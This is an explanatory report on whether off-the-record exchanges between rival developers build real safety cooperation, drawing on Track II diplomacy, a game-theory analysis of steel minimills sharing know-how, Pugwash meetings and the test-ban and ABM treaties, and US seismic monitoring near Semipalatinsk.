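# Do off-the-record exchanges between rival developers build real safety cooperation?

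## What off-the-record exchanges are and how to judge them

An off-the-record exchange is a private conversation held on the understanding that what is said, or who said it, will not become public. Here the rival developers are organisations competing to build the same powerful technology, or the states behind them. American and Soviet scientists talked this way about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and staff at competing AI companies now do so about dangerous behaviour in their models. The hope is that rivals will cooperate on safety because an accident at one developer can hurt the others, which gives each some reason to want the others to be careful. Sceptics answer that rivals also have reasons to mislead each other, and that privacy makes this easier.

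Whether the talks build real cooperation depends on the answers to three questions. Did they create trust that changed anyone's behaviour? Did one side share safety knowledge that the other used? Did the talks give participants a way to hide a programme, collect intelligence, gain a market advantage or fend off outside rules?

### Who talks, and under what rule

Diplomats sort talks between states by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments. The US Institute of Peace (USIP)'s *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* defines Track 1.5 as a conversation between outside experts and government officials acting in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 participants, such as academics and retired officials, are not serving officials but may influence them.

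The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the name "Track II". In *Track Two Diplomacy*, he traces it to a 1981 article in *Foreign Policy*. Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy* names the psychiatrist William D. Davidson as the article's co-author. The article described the new track as "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis", which is an odd basis for talks with a rival who may be lying. In Montville's fuller and more guarded definition of 1987, Track II helps official leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and in no way replaces official talks. The practice is older than the name. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, from a research centre in Ottawa, traces it to the early 1960s, when John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, brought together people close to power and steered them away from bargaining and towards a joint analysis of their dispute.

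Many private meetings of this kind run under the Chatham House Rule. As Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, words it, participants "are free to use the information received" but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of anyone else present. Chatham House (2001) dated the Rule to 1927, with a revision in 1992. The 2001 wording also barred participants from mentioning that they had heard the information at a meeting of the institute. An archived encyclopedia entry, *Chatham House Rule*, records another revision in 2002, which probably removed that clause. The institute can discipline a member who breaks the Rule, but it conceded in 2001 that elsewhere the Rule works only if people see it as morally binding.

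Under the Rule, participants may share what was said but not who said it. Chatham House reserves the phrase "off the record" for events that need stricter terms. The phrase has no official text, so two people can leave the same meeting with different ideas of whether they are barred only from repeating what they heard or also from acting on it. This report's broader definition of an off-the-record exchange includes both kinds of meeting. A non-disclosure agreement, by contrast, is a contract. It defines the confidential information, limits what the recipient may do with it, and lets the injured party sue over a breach. In one respect it reverses the Rule, since two companies may announce that they have signed one while the information it covers stays confidential.

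A government back channel is easy to confuse with all of these. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, defines it as official negotiation that the parties conduct in secret, and separates it sharply from Track II. USIP also applies the term to unofficial dialogues, as does the donor adviser Founders Pledge in *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*. The distinction is worth keeping because a back-channel negotiator can commit a government, unlike a retired ambassador at a workshop. But contact can become official after it starts. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, made discreet contact with the imprisoned Nelson Mandela and only afterwards told President P. W. Botha, who authorised the talks. From then on, in Wanis-St. John's account, they were official secret talks.

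Companies' nearest equivalents to diplomatic tracks range from a signed agreement between two firms to an engineer's phone call to a friend who works for a competitor.

### What privacy buys and what it costs

People speak differently in front of an audience. Wanis-St. John draws on older negotiation research to explain that negotiators try to look strong when their constituents are watching, and that a concession makes them look weak even if no agreement is possible without one. Without an audience, conceding does less damage to their image. USIP makes a similar case for Track 1.5, where officials can depart from their talking points and try out ideas that no ministry has yet approved.

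Before talks begin, deniability lets a government that has publicly refused to deal with an enemy find out quietly whether a deal is possible. Peter Jones, who runs and studies such dialogues, gives a well-known case in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015). The British prime minister John Major told the House of Commons that talking to the leaders of the Irish Republican Army "would turn my stomach", but his government had already opened secret discussions through intermediaries. Most people now would forgive the deception because of what came of it, but it misled Major's own voters. A company could use the same privacy to tell regulators one thing and its competitors another.

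Private talks can also start without a public consensus behind them, but they eventually need one. Pruitt (2008) warns that relying heavily on back channels can produce flimsy agreements that rest on too few people or dodge the major issues. Pruitt's remedy is to spend enough time assembling a broad central coalition, which requires much of the work that secrecy seemed to avoid.

The best natural experiment on whether privacy makes people more candid comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In 1993 the Federal Reserve began to release verbatim transcripts of the committee's meetings, so researchers can compare how members talked before and after. Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found evidence that publication had changed members' incentives to voice dissent, as their model of career-minded committee members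 had suggested. Hansen, McMahon and Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), analysed the transcripts with software that sorts language by topic. They found that members conformed more but also showed more discipline, as theory predicts when people know outsiders will judge their work. Discipline outweighed conformity on their measure of influence. Gardner and Woolley, in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), read transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and concluded that the committee's leadership had mattered more than transparency.

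This is decent evidence that publicity changes how people talk, but weaker evidence that privacy improves what they say. It also concerns colleagues who share an employer and a task, so it doesn't show that privacy makes competitors truthful.

The theory is discouraging on that point. A government that lies in treaty talks may face inspectors, and a company that lies in a securities filing may face prosecution, but someone who lies in a private meeting risks only the goodwill of the others in the room. The Chatham House Rule, read strictly, protects the speaker even if the listeners later discover the lie, because they still may not say who told it. Outsiders can't hold the speaker to account either, because if they hear the claim at all, they hear it without a name attached. Founders Pledge lists ways a participant might exploit this: collecting intelligence, exaggerating military capabilities,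 or running influence operations. It advises organisers to demand evidence for factual claims and to mark uncorroborated ones as such in any briefing to governments. This advice is sensible but falls well short of verification, which means checking a rival's statement without relying on the rival's word.

Whether a listener can check what a rival says off the record depends largely on the subject. Advice about methods can usually be tested by using it. If a rival warns that a valve fails in the cold, for example, the listener can put the valve in a freezer. The listener has no such test for statements about intentions or hidden programmes, such as a claim to have stopped work on a weapon, and may be badly hurt by believing one if it is false. One meeting may contain plenty of both kinds of statement.

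### The steel mills that helped their competitors

Eric von Hippel, an MIT economist who studies innovation, examined the easier kind of talk, the exchange of working methods, among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. The study appeared as a journal article in 1987 and as a book chapter, *Cooperation Between Rivals*, in 1988. About 40 firms ran minimills. Von Hippel chose the four largest and six others at random, then asked each whether it knew of any firm that behaved differently. Several named Quanex, a Houston company, which he added as the eleventh. He interviewed plant managers and other managers with firsthand knowledge of the manufacturing process, mostly by telephone, about what proprietary know-how their firms had developed and whether they gave any to competitors.

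All ten of the ordinary firms traded know-how, sometimes with direct rivals, but Quanex did not. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another mill, often an acquaintance from a professional conference, who would help if the request did not involve anything vital. Some firms went further, training a competitor's workers for free or sending their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. This hands-on help matters for safety because much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and people learn by working with someone who has it.

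Nobody kept a tally of the exchanges, but everyone expected something in return. Interviewees at both Bayou Steel and Chaparral said that exchanges "must be reciprocal". Quanex told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some minimills disagreed. It said its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal.

Von Hippel admits a weakness in his evidence. He could check claims about who had invented what by asking several firms, but he could not check each firm's account of its own trading. The reason to believe the managers is that they independently described much the same behaviour in detail, including one episode they were unlikely to have invented to impress anyone. A generally open firm had kept a small rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, roughly half of what a ton of ordinary wire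 rod cost to make in 1981. Its production staff then explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which made the sales department furious.

Von Hippel's explanation uses game theory. Suppose each of two firms has one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece is worth *r* to any firm that has it, plus a further *d* if only that firm has it. (Von Hippel writes these as *R* and *ΔR*.) If both firms share, each has two pieces and no exclusivity, for a total of 2*r*. In a single round, a firm does best by taking without giving. The table shows the payoffs for a modest and a large value of *d*.

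| What happens | Payoff to a firm | With *r* = 10, *d* = 4 | With *r* = 10, *d* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2*r* | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | *r* + *d* | 14 | 25 |
| It receives and does not give | 2*r* + *d* | 24 | 35 |
| It gives and does not receive | *r* | 10 | 10 |

With *d* at 4, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Each firm earns 4 more by withholding, whatever the other does. But each earns 20 if both share and only 14 if both withhold, so two firms that expect to meet again have a reason to keep sharing. With *d* at 15, that reason disappears, because each firm earns 25 if both withhold and still 20 if both share. Mutual sharing is better for the firms only when *r* is greater than *d*.

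Von Hippel doesn't calculate how likely another round must be for sharing to hold, but a standard result for repeated games gives the threshold. If one betrayal ends the sharing for good, sharing holds only when the chance of a further round is at least *d* divided by *r*. That is 40 per cent in the first case and 150 per cent in the second, so sharing can't hold in the second case.

The model fits behaviour outside steel rather well. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's team that they swapped most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract came up for competition, and started again once somebody had won it. For those few weeks, nobody had time to rediscover the same knowledge independently, so *d* rose sharply. Von Hippel's earlier working paper, *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986), reports that geologists at competing oil companies behaved the same way before auctions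 of drilling leases. Both examples are anecdotes from interviews, and von Hippel presents them as such, but they suggest that rivals will tend to stop sharing near the end of a race.

According to the working paper, even a fair trade shrinks a leader's percentage lead. If a firm with 11 useful techniques and a competitor with 10 trade ten for ten, they end up with 21 and 20, and the firm's lead falls from 10 per cent to 5. Von Hippel's team saw large innovative companies such as IBM and Kraft suppress trading by their staff, while smaller producers were more relaxed about it. In the steel study, by contrast, the best-equipped mills picked trading partners as good as themselves.

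### When the giver gains from a safer rival

A steel mill gains nothing when know-how saves its competitor money, but a company can gain when its competitor becomes safer. Von Hippel mentioned this in passing, citing chemical companies that told each other about the hazards of dioxin, but did not include it in his model.

In this reference's own extension, *h* is the benefit to the giver when the rival becomes safer. Suppose the giver would lose 100 if the rival had an accident, the safety method cuts the chance of that accident by 10 percentage points if the rival adopts it, and the chance of adoption is 60 per cent. Then *h* is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 6. Each firm gets *h* only when it gives.

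| What happens | Payoff to a firm | With *d* = 4, *h* = 6 | With *d* = 15, *h* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2*r* + *h* | 26 | 26 |
| Neither shares | *r* + *d* | 14 | 25 |
| It receives and does not give | 2*r* + *d* | 24 | 35 |
| It gives and does not receive | *r* + *h* | 16 | 16 |

In the middle column there is no longer a dilemma, because a firm does better by sharing whatever the other firm does. It earns 26 rather than 24 if the other firm shares, and 16 rather than 14 if the other firm keeps silent. A firm that shares loses *d* and gains *h*, so whenever *h* is larger than *d* it does better by sharing, even if it doesn't trust the other firm and gets no disclosure in return. The American disclosure of nuclear locks to the Soviet Union is the obvious candidate for this kind of case.

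In the right-hand column, exclusivity is worth more than the rival's safety, so no firm would share without getting something in return. Mutual sharing now beats silence by 26 to 25, whereas without *h* it lost by 5. But the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, and sharing is fragile because the required chance of another round is (*d* − *h*) divided by *r*, or 90 per cent. If *d* exceeds *r* and *h* together, no exchange makes sense.

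The outcome depends on the size of *h*, which enthusiasts can easily overrate. It is small if the rival would soon have found the method anyway or doesn't intend to use it. It could even be negative if a rival who feels safer pushes ahead faster. When *h* exceeds *d* for every competitor, it is fair to ask why the giver shares the method privately instead of publishing it. Sometimes there is a good reason, for example that the method also reveals how to defeat it, but sometimes the giver may be using secrecy to protect something else.

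### Five tests

A friendly meeting proves very little. Montville recalls press reports that during the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, Israeli negotiators wept at the hospital bed of a Palestinian counterpart who had fallen gravely ill. Montville then turns to the hard problem of how such trust can reach leaders who were not in the room. The following questions are meant to connect what happened in a meeting to what happened outside it.

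- Was the information new to the recipient? Rivals often tell each other what both already know, or what one of them is about to publish. Such talk may still have a use, since it reveals what the other side takes seriously, but no safety knowledge has moved.
- Did the recipient change its practice? In companies and laboratories this means knowledge transfer: the recipient took up a safety method and used it. Between governments it usually means policy transfer, the passage of an idea from an unofficial dialogue into an official decision. Useful traces include a redesigned part, a new procedure, a line in a treaty, or an official who attended the dialogue and later drafted the text.
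- Would the change have come anyway? Jones, writing about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, thinks that years of Track II talks probably did not cause it but "most certainly" helped to set the stage. The first half of that judgement is easier to support than the second, because nobody can rerun the negotiations with strangers at the table. Often the fair measure is time saved. Most of the know-how in the steel study was of a sort that a competent engineer could have worked out alone, given some months and a budget.
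- Could the recipient have caught a false statement? It could if the statement concerned a method to try out, or if inspectors, instruments or documents stood behind it. Otherwise any trust that grew up may have been justified, but it may equally have been luck.
- Who gained competitively? An exchange can improve safety and still hand one side a lead, a list of the other's weak points, or an argument against regulation. A gain of that kind doesn't cancel the safety benefit. It does bear on whether the loser will come back.

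An exchange can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The minimills, for instance, changed each other's practice and could test what they learned, but they would eventually have made most of these changes without help.

### Who writes the record

Most of what is known about private talks comes from participants, who are often the only witnesses and have reputations and sometimes funding at stake. Wanis-St. John complains that the literature on Israeli-Palestinian negotiation consists largely of memoirs in which insiders apportion blame and take credit "at the expense of analysis". In the 1990s, some Track II practitioners wrote that their work had contributed to the success of that peace process, which later collapsed. CIPS reports that many organisers never set out what a dialogue is supposed to achieve, so nobody can say afterwards whether it succeeded. Researchers evaluating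 dialogues have had to work around this gap.

Failures, meanwhile, mostly stay private, because few people write about dialogues that led nowhere and the promise of confidentiality gives them a reason not to. This can heavily skew the published record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 dialogues in 100 achieve something, and that participants publish accounts of 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 that failed. A reader who collects every published account would find 8 successes among 17 dialogues and conclude that the method works nearly half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

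The bias runs both ways. A success may depend on a government being able to claim an idea as its own, and in that case the people who supplied it keep quiet. Deception is the hardest to detect because its victims don't know there is anything to report, and it may come to light only when an archive opens or an insider defects. A participant's statement that a dialogue built trust is therefore weak evidence on its own. It is stronger when the other side's papers agree with it, when the participant had something to lose by saying it, or when outsiders can inspect a concrete change, such as a rebuilt device or a published procedure.

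## Scientists' meetings and the first arms control treaties, 1957 to 1972

American and Soviet scientists began to meet privately in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Two years earlier, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the 1957 meeting to discuss it, and 22 scientists attended (Kraft and Sachse 2020). The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs became a regular event, with delegates from both blocs and from non-aligned countries. In the first years, American physicists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with Soviet physicists. The conferences took up many subjects, including locks for nuclear weapons in 1963, but their diplomatic reputation rests mostly on their discussions of nuclear testing and missile defence.

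### Who attended and who supervised them

A smaller group, which its members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, grew up beside the conferences. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, organising began in 1961. In 1963 Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the group and the Ford Foundation funded it. Doty's Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The group held its first meeting, off the record, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. By 1967 both chairmen thought these small meetings achieved more than the big conferences.

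The members held no mandate from their governments, but they were very well connected. The seven Americans who went to Moscow for a meeting in December 1967 included Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser about a year later. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists present or past government posts for several of the others. Ten people spoke on the Soviet side. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the confidential record that the Americans kept, reports that about nine more, some of them officials, sat in the back row and said nothing. It is the best surviving inside account of such a meeting.

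The Soviet government chose its Pugwash delegates, watched them and tried, with mixed success, to dictate their arguments. Its control had weakened by the mid-1960s, but it still followed the discussions, and one Soviet participant was a KGB agent.

Washington relied on briefings. About three weeks before the Moscow meeting, officials told the American scientists what they wanted to learn, including whether the "Tallinn" defence system was meant to stop missiles and what the new mobile missiles and orbital weapons were for, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Under Secretary of State Foy Kohler also advised the group to stop using the word "freeze", which had picked up bad associations, and to avoid the embassy, even if that meant finding another interpreter. In Moscow, the arms control expert George Rathjens asked about Tallinn and the orbital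 weapons, explaining that without clear answers the United States would assume the worst and overreact. The next Soviet speaker addressed a different point. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who followed him, complained about American rocket bases in Spain and Lebanon, which the Americans said did not exist.

This was mild intelligence collection, since the Soviet side could see what was happening and decline to answer. There was also some mild concealment. Millionshchikov said he assumed the Americans would tell any reporters that they were in Moscow on a purely scientific visit.

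Critics in the West charged that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda. In the early years, the Soviet government did hope to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy. The second day of the Moscow meeting was devoted to Vietnam. Millionshchikov urged the Americans, as scientists, to help publicise the programme of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement fighting the South Vietnamese government, and to make clear that the United States had to withdraw. Kissinger replied by explaining at length why withdrawal was difficult.

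In their defence, the participants said they could still talk frankly. Wiesner said at the end of the meeting that both sides had spoken freely and without fear. Kapitsa was most struck that neither side had felt any need to compliment the other, which he took as proof that they were friends. Soviet delegates could lose their places if they strayed too far from the official line, but Western scientists would have had no reason to take them seriously if they never strayed from it.

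### How a private remark became an offer

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the main obstacle, because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites each year, but the Soviet government worried that the inspectors would spy.

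A careless remark had already caused trouble that summer. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, reportedly said at the Geneva airport in July that detection stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary after all. Washington told him the same day that it had not decided to give up the stations or reduce the number of inspections, according to a message quoted in an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

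In September the tenth Pugwash conference met in London, where three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement in favour of "black boxes", which were sealed, unmanned seismic stations. As the Federation of American Scientists described the plan that November, an international authority would check the boxes periodically and analyse their records. Better records would leave fewer tremors unexplained, so there would be fewer reasons to send an inspector. The idea was reasonable, and in 1986 American scientists did set up seismic monitoring inside the Soviet Union.

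On 19 December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year and three automatic stations. He seems to have thought this would settle the matter. He described the black boxes as a British proposal to which the United States had agreed. Kennedy replied on 28 December (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963) that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, and that the Americans who signed it had spoken only for themselves. None of them had discussed it with responsible officials, and none was a seismologist. Khrushchev's three stations were also in the wrong places, outside the areas with the most earthquakes.

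The two leaders also disagreed about what Americans had said in private about the number of inspections. Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, brought back another version from Moscow, which he visited on a private mission for the Vatican. Khrushchev told Cousins to see a man named Zhukov, and Cousins passed on Zhukov's account to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. Rusk recorded it in the *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review* (Office of the Historian).

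| Supposed speaker | Listener | Inspections a year | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Deputy minister Kuznetsov | 2 to 4 | Khrushchev's letter, as Kennedy restated it |
| Dean | Deputy minister Kuznetsov | 8 to 10 | Dean's own denial, in the same reply |
| Wiesner | Zhukov | 2 or 3 | Zhukov, through Cousins and Rusk |

The evidence against Wiesner is weak. It passed through three people before it was written down, and Zhukov was lobbying at the time and told Cousins that Khrushchev "has to have some results" from his policy towards the West. The dispute over Dean is one man's word against another's. But the documents do establish what Khrushchev told Kennedy he believed, and that Washington had authorised no such number. Its previous demand had been for 12 to 20.

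Khrushchev could easily have mistaken the private remarks for a sign that Washington had come to accept the Soviet number. A Soviet scientist who signed a proposal abroad had probably cleared it with someone first, and Khrushchev might naturally have assumed the same of an American. The number was also familiar, because the Soviet Union had suggested two or three inspections some time before.

American and Soviet officials held ten meetings about the ban in January 1963. They exchanged some useful information, including a list of 73 Soviet seismic stations, according to a second *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian. But the Americans repeated that two or three inspections were not enough, the Soviets would discuss only what Khrushchev's letters had offered, and on 31 January the Soviet Union ended the talks. By March the Americans had lowered their figure to seven, The Harvard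 Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported, which left the two sides four or five inspections a year apart. They never closed that gap, and on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would permit no inspections, according to a cable the diplomat Averell Harriman sent that day, reproduced in a third *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian. The treaty that followed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

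The misheard number was not the only obstacle to a complete test ban. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner called the inspection quota the principal issue but complained that the United States had no clear position on many of the others. In July the two countries' scientists still disagreed about whether instruments alone could identify an underground test, as Harriman noted in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. But the misunderstanding wasted a Soviet concession. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that he considered inspection unnecessary and had accepted a few visits only for the sake of an agreement. He had presumably had to defend that concession at home, and when it was not enough, he was in a poor position to offer more. By Zhukov's account, Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked", so the private remarks had reduced trust.

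The scientists at Pugwash were responsible only for the black boxes. The disputed numbers came from conversations with an ambassador and a White House adviser. But in every case the listener could not tell an opinion from an offer. The Americans seem to have been more careful later. Doty opened the 1967 meeting by saying that the group would speak as individuals and would distinguish their views from the administration's where necessary. When Millionshchikov wanted to add the weapons levels the two countries might agree on, Wiesner told him that they were not negotiating. When the scientists had offered to carry some American seismic data to Moscow, Kohler had insisted that officials deliver it first.

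### The case against missile defence

Admirers of Pugwash usually point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists came to believe that these missiles would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, though most people would expect the opposite. The scientists had two reasons, which some invented numbers can illustrate.

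The first concerns the arms race. Suppose a planner wants 100 warheads to reach their targets, and the enemy is building a defence that might stop three in every four. A cautious planner will therefore ask for 400 warheads, even if the defence will probably stop only one in ten. If it does stop only one in ten, 360 will get through instead of 100, and the defence will have made things much worse for the people it was meant to protect.

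The second concerns a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 150. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack. But if one side strikes first and destroys 850 of the other's missiles on the ground, it faces only 150 in return and can stop them all. Each side then has a reason to shoot first, and knows that the other does too.

The Americans took this argument to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964 and proposed a ban on missile defences. The Soviet delegates rejected it. Millionshchikov recalled in 1967 that they "had not even thought it necessary to analyze it", since nobody who remembered the destruction of the Second World War could tell the Soviet public to go without a defence. Then came the informal meetings, including the one in Cambridge that June. Two American scientists who had met Millionshchikov before and after these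 meetings thought that he had become sympathetic by the end of the year. Frank von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credits him and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to bring their government round. (This von Hippel is a physicist, not the economist who studied the steel mills.)

If the scientists' meetings changed Soviet thinking on missile defence, the change took years. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, and rejected the American argument for limiting missile defences. According to the Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders then delayed arms talks by tying them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968 Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia just before the two governments were due to announce talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was not signed until 1972, under President Nixon. It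 allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. A companion agreement limited offensive missiles.

The 1967 record only partly supports the story that American scientists converted Soviet ones. Soviet views had certainly shifted since Udaipur, because the Soviet side itself put "ways of reducing" missile defences on the agenda. The rocket scientist Anatoli Blagonravov conceded that defences could affect how many offensive missiles a country built. But Aleksandr Shchukin, another academician, repeated at length the official view that defence was perfectly moral. He also pointed out a weakness in the American proposal to keep defences "thin" enough not to upset the balance with offensive missiles, saying that a system that thin would be a cobweb, which would stop nothing. The Soviet scientists may have agreed with more than they could admit,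 since officials were sitting behind them.

The clearest change at the meeting was in the American position. In 1964 the Americans had wanted to ban only defensive weapons, while the Soviet side had always insisted on dealing with offensive and defensive weapons together. Wiesner now accepted the Soviet approach in his discussion paper, and Millionshchikov said he was "very satisfied with the change". The agreements of 1972 covered both kinds of weapon, so each side could claim to have taught the other something.

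Millionshchikov also explained why he would not yet take the American questions to his government. He said that if he recommended them to a leader, he would be examined like a student, and he wanted to study the matter first so that he could answer. This suggests that any influence on Soviet policy depended on Soviet scientists understanding the argument well enough to defend it without American help.

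### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the main argument that they did, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers on both sides. He concludes that outsiders of this kind were at times crucial because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. His evidence on missile defence is largely circumstantial. The Soviet scientists, or their superiors in the academy, could reach Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of the Soviet commission on arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. The Soviet government later began to justify limits in terms of strategic stability, both in public and in private talks with the Americans.

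There is very little direct evidence that a scientist persuaded a leader. In *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy, Evangelista says that the Soviet archives hold less than one might hope. Kraft (2018) writes that historians know remarkably little about the impact of groups like Pugwash. The change in Soviet language is also ambiguous, because a government that wanted a deal for other reasons would have found it convenient to discuss stability in American terms.

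Cost was one of the other reasons, though probably the weakest. A 1964 American estimate put the cost of a large system at $15 billion to $20 billion at least. Kohler thought in 1967 that Kosygin worried about military spending, but was not sure about Brezhnev. Yet Kosygin rejected limits at Glassboro, and the Soviet Union kept paying for a rapid build-up of offensive weapons after the treaty.

Technical failure is a much better explanation. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, judged that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the defences around Moscow. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that the system could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles. If Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up little by signing the treaty, because the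 weapon did not work and they could keep the installation around Moscow anyway.

Superpower bargaining also mattered. Nixon's officials valued the treaty as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat, according to the National Security Archive, and Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms control success. By then the United States had announced its own missile defence, supposedly against China, though some Soviet scientists privately suspected it was aimed at the Soviet Union. A ban at the time of the Udaipur meeting would have stopped a Soviet programme already under construction, but a few years later it would stop an American one as well, which made it a better bargain for Moscow.

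Neither cost nor bargaining would easily have persuaded a government to give up a defence that it thought would work. How much the scientists' argument mattered therefore depends largely on what Soviet leaders believed about the technology by about 1970, and the evidence on that is unclear. The argument may have been decisive if they still had hopes for the technology, but if they had already given up on it, they would probably have signed without hearing about strategic stability from anyone. The two possibilities seem about equally likely. Even in the second case, the exchanges may have had some influence, since leaders would have learned about technical failures from scientists, some of whom had spent years hearing from Americans how easily an attacker could defeat a defence.

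Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument against missile defences outside the off-the-record meetings. On 16 January 1964, the same month as the Udaipur meeting, the head of the US arms control agency, William Foster, proposed over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up large missile defences. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's memoirs on the conversation. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin publicly made the case against missile defence in *Scientific American*. Garwin also travelled to Moscow with the study group, as he recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. The off-the-record meetings were therefore not the only source of the idea, and at most they made it credible sooner.

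The treaty's direct effect on safety was probably small too. The American scientists had warned that missile defences would drive each side to build more warheads. After 1972 there were hardly any defences to overcome, but the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly. The treaty did more for relations between the two governments, as part of their first bilateral agreement to limit strategic arms, and it made later negotiations easier.

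The private meetings did have one advantage over a lunch with an ambassador, because a Soviet official had good reason to suspect an American official who recommended giving up a defence. Soviet scientists at the meetings could check the technical argument with their own engineers, and also check whether the Americans meant it. Wiesner reminded them in Moscow that he and Ruina had given their own government the same advice, and that he had attacked the American system in *Look*, a popular magazine.

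## Test monitoring and hidden biological weapons, 1979 to 1994

The scientists who signed the "black box" statement in 1962 wanted sealed seismic stations on Soviet soil. In 1986 American seismologists set up manned stations there, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group in New York. In the same years the US National Academy of Sciences was discussing biological weapons in confidence with the same Soviet academy. The seismologists brought back recordings that any specialist could analyse, while the biologists brought back a detailed but false account of an anthrax epidemic, which their chairman largely believed.

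### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The physicist Thomas Cochran negotiated the agreement for the NRDC in May 1986. Cochran (1987) wrote in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that it was meant to show that seismometers inside a country could verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans could put three stations within 125 miles of the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists could put three at a similar distance from the American site in Nevada, on land the US government did not own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that the first American station went up on 9 July.

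A seismometer records ground motion. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different patterns of waves. The signal from a small explosion fades with distance, high frequencies first, so nearby stations can detect explosions that would be lost in the background noise at a station abroad.

The stations could also help with a dispute about the size of Soviet tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a limit of 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, but the conversion depends on the local rock. Waves from Semipalatinsk lose less strength as they travel than waves from Nevada. Suppose, in round numbers, that magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield,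 and that a Semipalatinsk explosion registers 0.4 higher than an identical one in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada conversion would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.4/0.8, or about 3.2, and would mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 470 kilotons. Measurements near the Soviet site could help correct such an error. Opponents of a test ban treated the uncertainty as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring, a view that van der Vink and Paine call a misrepresentation.

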